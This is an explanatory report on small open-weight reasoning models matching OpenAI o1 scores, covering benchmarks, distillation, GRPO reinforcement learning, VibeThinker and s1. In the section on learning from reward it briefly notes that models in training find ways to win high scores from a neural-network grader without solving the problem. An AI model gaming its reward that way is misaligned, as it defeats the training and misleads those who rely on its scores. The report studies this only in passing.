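# Small open reasoning models that match earlier frontier scores

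## Small open models, long reasoning and the scores they were measured against

Small open reasoning models are language models that anyone can download, that fit on a single consumer graphics card, and that write out their reasoning at length before answering. The first appeared in late 2024. Within months, several had matched or beaten competition mathematics and programming scores that OpenAI's o1 series, the leading reasoning models at the time, had set that autumn.

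OpenAI ran the o1 models on its own servers, where it could monitor their use, refuse requests and switch the models off. Nobody has that control over a model that someone has downloaded to their own computer. So it matters how fast this level of performance spread from company servers to private machines, and just as much whether the small models also match o1 outside mathematics. A model that solves competition problems as well as o1 may or may not be as much help to someone who wants to break into a computer network or grow a pathogen.

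### Parameters, tokens and open weights

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and produces a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. The technology outlet VentureBeat equates 131,000 tokens with a 300-page book, or a little over 400 tokens a page.

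The parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside the formula, and training nudges them until the predictions are good. When a developer publishes the weights, the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, run it and train it further. Developers who publish weights often don't publish the training data.

"Small" here means at most about 40 billion parameters. The limit comes from memory, because a graphics card has to hold all the parameters at once to run at full speed. Each parameter takes two bytes at the usual precision. Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model card for an early open reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists 32.5 billion parameters, which take up 65 gigabytes (GB). The best consumer cards have 24 or 32 GB. Hobbyists therefore round each parameter to four or five bits, which usually reduces quality slightly. *QwQ*, by the software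 developer Simon Willison (2024), describes running the model from a 20 GB download. Willison's *QwQ-32B* (2025) lists compressed files of 17.2 to 34.8 GB for its successor, QwQ-32B.

DeepSeek-R1, the best-known open reasoning model of early 2025, is not small. It has 671 billion parameters, which take up more than 330 GB even at four bits each. It uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which reduces the computation but not the memory it needs, because the next token may use different ones.

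The text takes up memory too. By a rough calculation, reasoning that fills QwQ-32B-Preview's 32,768-token limit, about 75 book pages, needs another 8 or 9 GB. Long reasoning can therefore run out of memory on a 24 GB card, even though the model itself fits comfortably.

Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware needs no account with a provider and leaves no record there, and no one can withdraw their copy. OpenAI has retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its API, but a copy of QwQ-32B-Preview saved in 2024 still runs.

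### Why it helps to write out the working

The model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token. The text passes once through a stack of layers (64 in QwQ-32B-Preview) to produce a prediction. If the model has to write the answer first, the whole solution must fit into that single pass.

Take 47 × 36. Without any working, the model has to produce "1692" straight after the equals sign. The leading digits depend on partial products and carries that appear nowhere in the text, and a weak model will tend to write a number of about the right size, such as 1682. With working, it goes in steps:

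- 47 × 30 = 1410
- 47 × 6 = 282
- 1410 + 282 = 1692

This written working is called the chain of thought. Each line is easy, and the model predicts it from the text so far, including earlier results. When the model reaches the sum, it can copy both products from the lines above.

Writing out the steps also makes errors visible. Suppose the model writes 272 in the second line and arrives at 1682. If it then checks the answer by subtracting 3 × 36 = 108 from 50 × 36 = 1800, it gets 1692. The two results should match but don't, so the model can go back and find the mistake. Current models multiply two-digit numbers without writing out any steps, but the same limit applies to a competition problem that takes a dozen dependent steps.

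Real transcripts look much like this. When Willison asked QwQ-32B-Preview how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", it counted, wrote "Wait, but maybe I miscounted", and spelled out the word letter by letter to get three. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a longer example, in which a partly trained model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides until it had a fourth-degree polynomial, then broke off and started again from the original equation. The developers had rewarded only correct answers in the required format, without showing the model how to do this. Partway through training, the model suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often.

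The two ways to train a model to reason at length are reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce text that a stronger one wrote.

Long reasoning takes time and computation. When Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, the model wrote a lengthy essay, starting in Chinese, and generated output continuously for 227 seconds before the drawing was finished. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, shows accuracy on competition mathematics rising steadily as the model uses more computation on each answer. The chart plots computation on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the computation.

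OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It also did not publish its training method, and *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this led to many attempts at replication. Other developers knew that o1 used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and they had its scores to aim at.

### Four benchmarks

Most of those scores come from tests with answers that a program can check.

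**AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong US high-school students. The questions use only school topics such as algebra, counting, geometry and number theory, but each takes several steps and usually an insight. Every answer is a whole number from 000 to 999, so grading only requires comparing two numbers, and a blind guess is right about once in a thousand tries. "AIME 2024" means the 30 questions from that year's two papers, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points and a five-point gap between models is one or two questions. The usual measure is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves on a single attempt, and testers often average it over many runs of the whole set.

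**MATH-500** has 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, which OpenAI selected from a larger collection. The grader compares the final answer, sometimes a fraction or a formula, with a reference answer. By late 2024 the top scores left little room for improvement. Muennighoff and colleagues list Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary open model without reasoning training, at 84.0, just below o1-preview's 85.5. On AIME 2024 the same two models score 26.7 and 44.6, so similar MATH-500 scores are weak evidence that two models are equally capable.

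**LiveCodeBench** uses recent problems from programming contests. The model writes a program, and the grader runs it against test cases. Each problem is dated, so testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. This guards against contamination, which occurs when the training data includes test problems or close copies of them. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, used problems from August 2024 to January 2025.

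**GPQA Diamond** has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at doctoral level. Each has four options, so guessing yields 25%, and grading means checking the chosen letter. OpenAI recruited experts with doctorates in the relevant fields for comparison, and they scored 69.7%. The questions usually require specialist knowledge as well as reasoning, so this is the only one of the four tests where long reasoning alone may not be enough.

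GPQA gains also differed widely between subjects, which the overall score does not show. The physics score rose from 59.5 for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before the series, to 92.8 for o1, and the chemistry score rose from 40.2 to 64.7. The biology score rose from 61.6 to 69.2, a gain of only about one and a half questions, because just 19 of the 198 questions are in biology.

### The scores to match

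These are the reference figures as Muennighoff and colleagues list them, all from OpenAI's own reports:

| Model | Public release | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 74.4 | 77.3 |

OpenAI published the scores in the o1 row on 12 September, when the public could use only o1-preview and o1-mini. The full model reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December, as VentureBeat (2024) reported, and developers began to get access on 17 December. The time open models took to catch up with o1 is therefore twelve weeks shorter when measured from the ChatGPT release than from the publication of the scores.

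Reported scores also vary between announcements. OpenAI (2024) reported 79.2 on AIME and 75.7 on GPQA Diamond for the version of o1 released to developers. In the same announcement, o1-preview scored 42.0 on AIME, compared with 44.6 in the September post, so differences of two or three points mean very little. The number of attempts matters more, and a fair comparison uses the same procedure for both models. When OpenAI drew 64 answers to each AIME question and took the most common one, o1-preview rose from 44.6 to 56.7 and o1 from 74.4 to 83.3.

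The o1-mini row is unusual because the model was smaller and cheaper than o1-preview (OpenAI did not give its parameter count), yet beat it by 25 points on AIME. Jason Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, called a small model passing 60% on that test "so good that it's hard to believe", in a remark that Willison reposted. On GPQA Diamond, o1-mini trailed by 13 points, which OpenAI (2024) attributed to its lack of broad world knowledge when announcing the model. The gap is far wider on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, where the *o1 System Card* from OpenAI (2024) lists o1-preview at 42% and o1-mini at 7%.

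Hacking followed the same pattern in the first pair of reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In competitive programming, o1-mini was well ahead, with a rating of 1650 on the contest site Codeforces against o1-preview's 1258. But it did worse on capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable systems. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, o1-mini solved 28.7% and o1-preview solved 43.0%. These challenges were only of high-school level, and the results come from a single company's test of its own models.

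None of the three models is still a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models publicly available at a given date. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. According to its *o1* page, o1 ranked first of 86 models on that index at its release and now ranks 124th of 248. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. A model that matches o1 today matches a frontier model from two years ago.

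### From o1-preview to VibeThinker-3B

The main releases, in order:

- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases o1-preview and o1-mini, with closed weights.
- **November 2024:** Alibaba's Qwen team releases QwQ-32B-Preview. Its model card calls it experimental, strong in mathematics and coding, and prone to circular reasoning that never reaches an answer.
- **January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-R1 on the 20th, by Epoch AI's dating. With it come several much smaller models distilled from its output.
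- **January 2025:** Muennighoff and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and the University of Washington, produce s1-32B by training an existing open model on 1,000 worked examples. They publish the data and code along with the weights.
- **March 2025:** Alibaba releases QwQ-32B, the finished successor to the preview. Alibaba (2025) advertises that it runs on consumer-grade hardware.
- **June 2026:** VibeThinker-3B appears, with about 3 billion parameters, less than a tenth of the size of the models above that fit on one card.

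The practical value of matching frontier scores is debatable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say flatly in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used even the full DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it came close to o1 on their chosen benchmarks.

From the start, small models compared better with frontier models in mathematics than in science. In the table that Muennighoff and colleagues compiled, QwQ-32B-Preview beat o1-preview on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, 50.0 to 44.6, but trailed it on the GPQA Diamond science test, 54.5 to 73.3. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than QwQ-32B-Preview on both, with 72.6 and 62.1. It beat o1-mini on both tests and came within two points of o1 in mathematics, but was still 11 points behind o1-preview in science.

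## Training experiments: copying a stronger model's reasoning and learning from reward

DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model to copy R1's reasoning, without reinforcement learning, and it came within two points of o1 on AIME 2024. Other small models reached similar scores through reinforcement learning, usually after being trained to copy a stronger model's reasoning.

Whether small models gain more from copying or from reward affects how fast reasoning ability can spread. If they improve mainly by copying, their developers need reasoning text from a stronger model, and a company can slow them down by hiding that text, as OpenAI did with o1. Hiding it achieves little if small models already have most of the skill and only need to practice with reward.

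### How distillation works

To build its training examples, DeepSeek started with problems that had known answers. A model wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept only the ones that reached the right answer. It also threw out text that mixed languages or was hard to read. That left about 600,000 worked solutions. DeepSeek then added about 200,000 examples of ordinary chatbot tasks, such as creative writing and translation.

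The set consists mostly of problems that a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* lists 395,285 mathematics samples, averaging 6,094 tokens (about 14 book pages), and 211,129 coding samples, but only 10,124 science samples.

According to DeepSeek-AI's section on the data, a version of R1 from partway through training wrote the 600,000 solutions used to train the distilled models. The other samples came from the data pipeline for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. When DeepSeek-AI presents the distilled models, however, it describes all of this data as R1's output.

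The student is an existing open model, either from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family or from Meta's Llama 3 family. Training it works as follows:

1. A program gives the student a problem and the teacher's solution up to some point.
2. The program looks up the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote next, and computes a penalty, which is large if that probability is small.
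3. The program adjusts the student's parameters so that the penalty shrinks.

This penalty is the loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to replicate R1, give it as the negative logarithm of the probability of the teacher's whole solution. Written out token by token, for a problem x and a solution with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

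Suppose the student is training on a solution to 47 × 36 that begins "47 × 30 = 1410". Given everything up to the equals sign, it assigns "1410" a probability of 0.6 (treating it as a single token), which adds −log 0.6, or 0.51, to the loss. A probability of 0.01 would add 4.61, so the correction would be much stronger. DeepSeek went through its 800,000 samples two or three times in batches of 64, making roughly 12,600 corrections per pass.

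The formula weights every token equally, so training corrects the student for failing to predict "wait" in the same way as for failing to predict the result of a multiplication. The student therefore learns the teacher's habits, such as checking a result or starting again, along with the mathematics. These habits matter more after training, because the student then has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes.

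### The distilled models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters

DeepSeek released six students. The "vote" column gives the score for the most common of 64 answers.

| Size | Starting model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 52.7 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 83.3 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
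| 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 80.0 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 83.3 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 86.7 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |

GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 9.3 on AIME 2024 in the same comparison, and even the smallest student tripled that score. But on GPQA Diamond, the smallest student scored less than nine points above the 25 expected from guessing.

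The 14-billion-parameter student model may already have matched o1-mini in mathematics. Its score of 69.7 on AIME 2024 is clearly above the 63.6 that DeepSeek-AI lists for o1-mini and about equal to the 70.0 in OpenAI's own report. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up about 7 GB, so it fits on many ordinary gaming graphics cards.

Scores rise steeply up to 14 billion parameters and then flatten. This trend does not isolate the effect of size, because the starting models also differ in other ways. The two smallest Qwen students began as specialised mathematics models, and the largest student comes from a different model family. These differences probably explain why the 7B Qwen student beats the 8B Llama student by five points on AIME but trails it slightly in coding.

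Copying was cheap once the teacher model existed. DeepSeek-AI puts the cost of creating the samples at about $10,000, for 5,000 GPU hours. R1's reasoning training cost $294,000 in total, not counting the base model, which DeepSeek had already paid to train. Because R1's weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can generate more samples.

### How a model learns from reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own solutions and a program grades them the way it would grade benchmark answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to grade reasoning problems, because a model in training tends to find ways to get high scores from such a network without solving the problem.

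A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the model nearly always solves a problem, one more success carries hardly any information, whereas a success on a problem it usually fails is worth reinforcing strongly. Older methods estimate the expected reward with a second network, often about as large as the model itself. DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), does without the second network. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the rest of the group. The advantage of answer i is

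Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group.

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these scores. If only one of the eight answers were correct, it would get about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each.

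If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Two safeguards keep the updates small. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio ρ between its new and its old probability, and the quantity it tries to increase is

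min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

The "clip" function limits ρ to a range around 1. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer beyond 1.2 times its old value brings no further benefit in that update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that distance.

Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. A solution that contains a blunder but happens to end on the right number therefore gets credit for the blunder too. Over many questions this mostly averages out, since blunders lead to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Zhang and colleagues also describe two biases that later researchers found in the formula:

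- **Length:** GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer. A long wrong answer therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short one, which can push the model towards rambling when it is wrong.
- **Difficulty:** Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to its 671-billion-parameter base model without any worked examples. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, the AIME 2024 score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9. Late in the run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length of the answers jumped.

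### One base model, trained both ways

Would the same procedure work on a small model? DeepSeek tried it on Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of its own 32B student. It trained this model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* sets the two results side by side:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
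|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation alone | 72.6 | 83.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

The model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview when trained with reinforcement learning, and far better when trained by distillation. DeepSeek-AI concluded that small models trained with this kind of reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still perform worse than distilled ones. In its earlier attempts, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

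The two versions started from the same base model, but they trained on different sets of problems, and DeepSeek did not match the amount of computation. The distilled model also benefited indirectly from the reinforcement learning used to train its 671-billion-parameter teacher. The experiment therefore shows that copying is the better choice for someone who already has a strong teacher. It is weaker evidence of how far reinforcement learning can take a 32B model, because it tests only one recipe.

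Better training methods followed within months. Zhang and colleagues list five later projects that started from the same base model and used reinforcement learning without distillation. Four of them scored between 48.1 and 50.0 on AIME 2024, and the fifth, VAPO, reached 60.4. VAPO closed only about half of the gap between DeepSeek's two versions, even though its method was tuned for exactly this kind of problem. It brought back the second network that GRPO had dropped, after training it to make better estimates. It also counted all tokens equally, which removes the length bias.

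### Reinforcement learning after distillation

The small models that did best combined the two methods. QwQ-32B, Alibaba's finished model from March 2025, also starts from Qwen2.5-32B. In its model card, Qwen describes QwQ-32B as competitive with DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, and lists both supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers, as in distillation) and reinforcement learning. Qwen doesn't disclose there who or what wrote the examples. QwQ-32B is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning should be part of training a strong small model, but we can't tell from it what reinforcement learning does alone.

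Two other projects started openly from DeepSeek's distilled models. The Agentica Project made DeepScaleR-1.5B by applying GRPO to the smallest student, using about 40,000 competition problems. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 28.9 to 43.1. Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, did the same with the 7B and 32B students to make Skywork-OR1. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* that an early version of the 32B model scored 79.7 and the final one 82.2. The final score is slightly above the 79.8 of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning the model had originally copied.

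He and colleagues spent much of their effort on keeping the model's answers varied. In reinforcement learning a model tends to settle early on one way of attacking each problem. Its eight or sixteen attempts then look alike and succeed or fail together, the advantages shrink to zero, and progress stops. He and colleagues found that the faster this happened, the worse the model generally scored in the end. They countered it in several ways:

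- They dropped problems that the starting model always or never solved.
- They made the model choose its tokens more randomly during training.
- They added a term to the training objective that rewards uncertainty whenever variety falls below a target.
- They removed the penalty for moving away from the reference copy, which had held back later progress.

What did reinforcement learning add to these models? A comparison with the voting scores of the distilled models they started from gives a hint:

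| Model after reinforcement learning | Score before | Score after | Vote of 64 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 28.9 | 43.1 | 52.7 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 55.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 72.6 | 82.2 | 83.3 |

In all three cases, the new model's single-attempt score is below the old model's score with voting. For example, the distilled 1.5B model produced the right answer more often than any other on about half of the AIME questions, but not reliably enough to get it on a single try. Much of the gain may therefore come from answering more consistently. The total scores can't confirm this, since a model could reach a similar score by solving different questions. But the results can be explained without assuming that the model learned any mathematics the distilled version lacked.

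### The teacher matters, and so does the choice of examples

Tian, Ji and colleagues (2025) compared three teachers in *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal*, whereas DeepSeek's comparison used one. The teachers were DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and AM-Thinking-v1, a 32-billion-parameter model from the researchers' own team at the Chinese property company Beike. Each teacher answered the same 1.89 million questions, retrying each one until an automatic check accepted the answer. The researchers then trained three copies of Qwen2.5-32B with the same settings, one on each teacher's answers.

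The smallest of the three teachers, AM-Thinking-v1, produced the best student. That student scored 84.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.4 for Qwen3's student and 70.9 for DeepSeek-R1's. The gaps were wider on AIME 2025, where the scores were 72.2, 62.2 and 52.8 in the same order. The team had an obvious interest in this outcome, but the design is strong. All three students trained on the same questions, and nearly all the answers they copied were correct, so the differences must come from how the teachers reasoned and wrote.

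Tian and colleagues suggest that AM-Thinking-v1's answers were easier to learn from. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a language model is about each next token. A perplexity of 2.5 is equivalent to choosing among 2.5 equally likely options. AM-Thinking-v1's answers averaged 2.5, R1's 2.9 and Qwen3's 3.0. This is consistent with AM-Thinking-v1 being the best teacher, but not with Qwen3 being a better teacher than R1.

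Output length also explains part of the pattern. On AIME 2024, the best student generated about 15,300 tokens per question and the worst about 11,900. In coding, however, R1's student generated the most, nearly 31,000 tokens per problem, but scored lowest.

More examples help, but with sharply diminishing returns. The survey by Zhang and colleagues collects AIME 2024 scores for 32B Qwen models that learned from sets of very different sizes:

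| Training set | Examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 16,700 | 63.3 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek's own | 800,000 | 72.6 |
| AM | 1,400,000 | 72.7 |

The first three models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scores 26.7 without this training. Training on 817 examples raised the score by about 30 points, and using at least a thousand times as many added only about 15 more. The s1 project got a similar result with 1,000 examples.

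The training sets also differ in quality. LIMO's developers chose their 817 examples from tens of millions of candidates. Another project, Light-R1, scored 73.0, matching DeepSeek's student model, after training on fewer than 80,000 mathematics solutions. Most of these were for problems that a weaker model usually got wrong.

### VibeThinker: the recipe at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters

Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, applied this approach to much smaller models in its VibeThinker series. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, VibeThinker-1.5B, which was trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek's smallest student was trained from the same base model, and DeepScaleR was trained from that student. On AIME 2024, the base model scores 6.7, DeepSeek's student 28.9, DeepScaleR 43.1 and VibeThinker-1.5B 80.3, which is half a point above DeepSeek-R1.

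Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning cost $7,800, based on 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 processors at $2 an hour. This figure excludes Alibaba's original training of the base model. Most of the training data came from public datasets.

The recipe has two phases, fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with GRPO. During fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues chose the versions of the model with the best chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, whereas developers usually save the version that is most often right on one attempt. They chose one version each for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics, then averaged the parameters of the four. This prepares the model for the second phase because GRPO needs at least one correct answer in each group of attempts. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem produces a correct answer in only about a third of groups of eight.

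The second phase is a version of GRPO that concentrates on problems which the model solves about half the time. It multiplies each advantage by

w = exp(−λD)

where D measures how far the model's success rate on the problem is from 50%. If λ is 1, a problem with four correct answers out of eight keeps its full weight, and one with a single correct answer gets 0.73. This works against GRPO's tendency to overweight very easy and very hard questions. The model trained on mathematics first and on code afterwards.

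VibeThinker-3B followed in June 2026. It starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a model specialised in programming, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a longer sequence of stages:

1. **Copying:** The model learns from solutions by "strong teacher models", which the team does not name. It keeps several different solutions to a problem where it can. A second round uses only long solutions to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B got wrong at least six times out of eight.
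2. **Reinforcement learning:** The model trains on mathematics, then code, then science, with room for 64,000 tokens. The 1.5B model had started with a shorter limit, but for the 3B model this damaged its ability to reason at length, and raising the limit later did not fully repair it.
3. **Copying from itself:** The team collects correct solutions from the versions saved during reinforcement learning and trains a single model on them. It prefers solutions that this model still finds fairly improbable, since they have more to teach.
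4. **Following instructions:** A last round of reinforcement learning rewards the model for sticking to users' requirements, such as a given format or number of items.

The mathematics stage also includes a step that shifts reward from long correct answers to short ones and leaves the rewards for wrong answers unchanged. If one correct answer takes 5,000 tokens and the other 10,000, their rewards become 1.2 and 0.8.

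The finished VibeThinker-3B scores 94.3 on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 runs, and 80.2 on LiveCodeBench v6. DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion parameters, scores 94.2 and 80.8 on the same tests. On LeetCode programming contests from April and May 2026, VibeThinker-3B passed all tests on its first submission in 123 of 128 attempts. It falls well behind the large models on science questions.

The model does even better in mathematics with more computation. Xu and colleagues had it solve each problem 32 times, pick out five key claims from each solution and check them without any outside checker. They then weighted the answers by how many claims had held up, and the AIME score rose to 97.1.

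### Was the skill already there?

These results have two possible explanations. The base model may have already acquired the skill from the vast amounts of mathematics and code in its pretraining data, in which case later training only taught it to use that skill. Or it may have learned the skill from the teacher model's text.

R1-Zero is the best-known evidence for latent skill, because it reached 77.9 on AIME with no teacher during reasoning training. But DeepSeek-AI acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web text originally used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them.

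DeepSeek ran a smaller experiment that addresses this objection. It started from Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before o1, so the model could not have been trained on text from OpenAI's reasoning models. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 for Alibaba's instruction-trained version. On AIME 2025, which did not exist when the base model came out, the scores were 18.1 and 4.6. Small models can evidently develop some long reasoning without copying a stronger model, but the improvement is limited. DeepSeek's distilled 7B model scored 55.5 on AIME 2024, though it started from a newer base.

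LIMO's 817 training examples also suggest that the model had latent skill. That is too few solved problems to teach a person competition mathematics, and a language model needs far more examples than a person does. The examples more likely taught the model to keep working, check its results and try another approach, using mathematics it had already learned. The scores alone can't prove this, because LIMO's solutions came partly from DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models and may also have contained useful methods.

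The argument that distillation imports skill from the teacher rests on experiments that hold the base model fixed. If the skill were already in Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning should have improved the model about as much as distillation did, but it helped much less. Even with 64 votes per question, the reinforcement-learning version scored only 60.0, below the distilled model's 72.6 on a single attempt, so inconsistent answers don't fully explain the gap. Still, the skill could be present in the base model but hard to find by trial and error. GRPO can strengthen only what the model happens to try, whereas a teacher's solution shows it an approach it might never have tried.

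Tian and colleagues' comparison of teachers is the most informative of these experiments because the base model, questions and training settings were all the same. Scores differed by 13 points on AIME 2024 and 19 on AIME 2025 depending on the teacher, so the student learns more from the text than just to think for longer. It could be learning mathematical technique or a better way to organise a long attempt, but the experiment doesn't show which. The best teacher was a 32B model, which suggests that the useful part of the text does not depend on the teacher's size.

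For 32B models, a combination of explanations best fits the evidence. The base model already has most of the mathematical knowledge, training on the teacher's text helps it use that knowledge over thousands of tokens, and reinforcement learning makes the result more reliable. If so, hiding a frontier model's reasoning would slow imitators only until a good open teacher appeared, and one has been available since January 2025.

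The evidence is weaker for the smallest models, where the gains are largest. Memorised test problems could explain part of VibeThinker-1.5B's rise from 6.7 to 80.3. Xu and colleagues reply that the model also rose from 4.3 to 74.4 on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model. The base model therefore could not have memorised those answers, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the teachers' solutions in the later training data. VibeThinker-3B's teachers are unnamed, and its published scores are for the finished model only. Separating the effect of the teachers' solutions from that of reinforcement learning would require training the same 3B base once on the solutions alone and once with reinforcement learning alone.

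## The s1 experiment: a thousand examples and forced thinking time

VibeThinker-3B went through so many training stages that it's impossible to tell from its scores which ones improved it. The s1 project had only one short stage, which used 1,000 published examples. Muennighoff and colleagues wanted the simplest way to produce a strong reasoning model that becomes more accurate when it thinks for longer. After training the model, they controlled its thinking time from outside while it was answering.

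### From 59,029 questions to 1,000

The team collected 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were mathematics problems from websites. The rest included science olympiads, law-school entrance tests, old AIME papers, crosswords and 182 probability questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question. The team removed questions that shared a run of eight words with a test question, then applied three filters:

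1. **Quality:** They dropped questions where the request to Gemini had failed or the text was faulty, for example because it referred to a missing image. This left 51,581.
2. **Difficulty:** They dropped every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could solve, which left 24,496.
3. **Diversity:** Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted the questions into subject areas. A program then repeatedly picked an area at random and drew one question from it, favouring those with long solutions, until it had 1,000.

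The team chose 384 of the 1,000 examples directly instead of through this random draw. These were old AIME questions, GPQA questions outside the Diamond set and MATH problems with long solutions, all of which Gemini had answered correctly. More than a third of the training set therefore came from the same three sources as the tests, though none of these examples were test questions.

A Claude model graded only 53.6% of the final solutions as correct. If that grading agrees with the earlier one, only about 150 of the other 616 solutions were right. Muennighoff and colleagues accepted the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason, whether or not each answer was correct. DeepSeek, by contrast, had discarded every wrong solution.

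Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or about 7 processor-hours. That would cost about $14 at the $2 an hour that the VibeThinker team assumed for a similar chip. This excludes the cost of Alibaba's training of the base model, the use of Gemini to generate the 59,029 solutions, and all the trial runs.

### How much the selection mattered

To test the filters, the team trained the same base model on other selections, with a cap of about 30,000 thinking tokens in each test:

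| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 chosen for diversity only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| 1,000 chosen by all three criteria | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,000 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

Training on the 1,000 questions with the longest solutions gave the best GPQA score, 59.6, but lower mathematics scores than the chosen set. Training on questions selected only for diversity did not change the AIME score.

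Training on the full set took 394 processor-hours, 56 times as many as training on the thousand examples, and got one more AIME question right. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13.3 points worse to 20 points better, so the two sets are indistinguishable on this test. The advantage of the thousand examples over a set chosen only for diversity is clearer, with an interval of 10 to 40 points.

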